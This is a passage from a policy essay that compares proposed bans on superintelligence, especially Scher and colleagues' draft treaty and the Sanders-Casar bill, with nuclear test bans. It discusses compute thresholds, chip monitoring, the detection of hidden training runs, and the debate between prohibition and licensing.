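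These checks might catch a large research programme, but they would be less likely to catch a few people with a good idea, who could keep it secret until they had the chips to use it. Interviews with researchers would also cover less of the work if AI systems did more of it, which METR's estimate suggests is already happening at Anthropic. A ban on AI research would raise the same fear of intrusive inspections as Indonesia's proposal to ban computer simulation of nuclear tests did, because much of the evidence would be in people's conversations and private files.

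### Permitted work on the same chips

A total nuclear test ban is clear for a 10 kt explosion because hardly any legal activity resembles one. The AI proposals would allow many activities that resemble the ones they forbid. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing models, so large data centres would still run, and their chips could also train new models.

A lower limit makes a forbidden run easier to hide in a large data centre. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 chips like the H100 would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 would take seven hours. To rule out one forbidden run in a year, a monitor there would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips' time. The comprehensive test ban has a similar weakness with very small explosions.

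Post-training could be especially difficult to identify. In some post-training, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, and producing those answers involves much the same computation as serving customers. R1's post-training used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the model's compute and eight times the draft treaty's limit for post-training.

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope engineers will later build tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips to distinguish training from use, which would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. Their system would therefore be closer to the on-site measurements that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1990 than to the distant stations of the International Monitoring System.

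Their rule about where chips may be kept is much easier to apply. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or other chips with the same computing power, outside a monitored facility. An inspector who found 1,000 chips in an unregistered warehouse would not have to show what they had computed, because their presence would be the violation. Iran's proposal to close all nuclear test sites would have worked similarly.

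The chip rule still contains a number, and it does not quite match the limits on training. Sixteen unmonitored H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, in 18 days and the post-training limit in six months. A full run of 10^24 FLOP would take them about five years. But 63 such groups in different buildings, with just over 1,000 chips in total, could finish in about a month if they could work together efficiently.

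Governments would also have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity data, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports. They think registering only new chips would not be enough, even if new chips soon greatly outnumbered old ones, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips remain. They also do not trust voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some chips.

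Concentrating chips in a few places makes secret violations harder, but a government could still expel the inspectors and start training openly. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, whereas the United States would need at least six months to prepare even a basic nuclear test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI, and it relies on sanctions or stronger measures to stop a government that breaks the agreement openly.

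### Prohibition or licensing

Those who want a prohibition argue that regulators do not yet have a sound test for deciding which AI systems to license. According to Scher and colleagues, neither developers nor regulators know how to make advanced AI reliably act on human values, and nobody can dependably predict when a new system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would take more intrusive checks than controlling training.

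This is a good argument against relying on safety tests alone. It is less convincing as a case that only a prohibition can be enforced, because the draft treaty also includes something close to licensing. The treaty's agency could stop a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the model showed worrying abilities, so officials would still have to decide which abilities were worrying.

Others would rather combine thresholds with testing and licensing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and apply to only one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Aguirre's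 plan would apply safety standards to systems above one compute threshold and set a legal limit at a higher one.

The objection to acting alone has some force. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. The sponsors answer the objection by seeking a wider ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as directing the United States to pursue agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere.

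One advantage of a national law over a treaty is that American officials could search a data centre in Texas or order a company to hand over its records without asking a rival state for access. That would make it easier to find out what a developer had done, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer's system had a forbidden trait.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

President Trump's view of AI is hard to reconcile with a ban modelled on the nuclear test bans. In September 2026 he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. The nuclear powers accepted a test ban while keeping their weapons and their ability to resume testing. A ban on superintelligence would ask governments to give up the technology that Trump thinks would decide the contest. Scher and colleagues argue that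 nobody would win, because a superintelligent system built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builders. Better monitoring could not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the technology would do.

Another objection to the comparison is that a nuclear test is an event, while the proposed bans on AI cover abilities. An explosion either happened or did not, even if monitors cannot tell which, but a system may be able to do something that nobody has yet asked it to do. Reason criticises the Sanders-Casar bill partly because it would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had caused. A limit on training compute avoids this objection because a training run is also an event. However, a training run is a much less direct sign of danger than a nuclear explosion is of a weapons programme.

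States gave up few civilian benefits when they agreed to stop nuclear explosions, whereas businesses, hospitals and scientists could all use better AI. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt companies and investors, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and question researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They defend the ban because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous, so their case depends much more on that judgement than on how clear a line the ban would draw.
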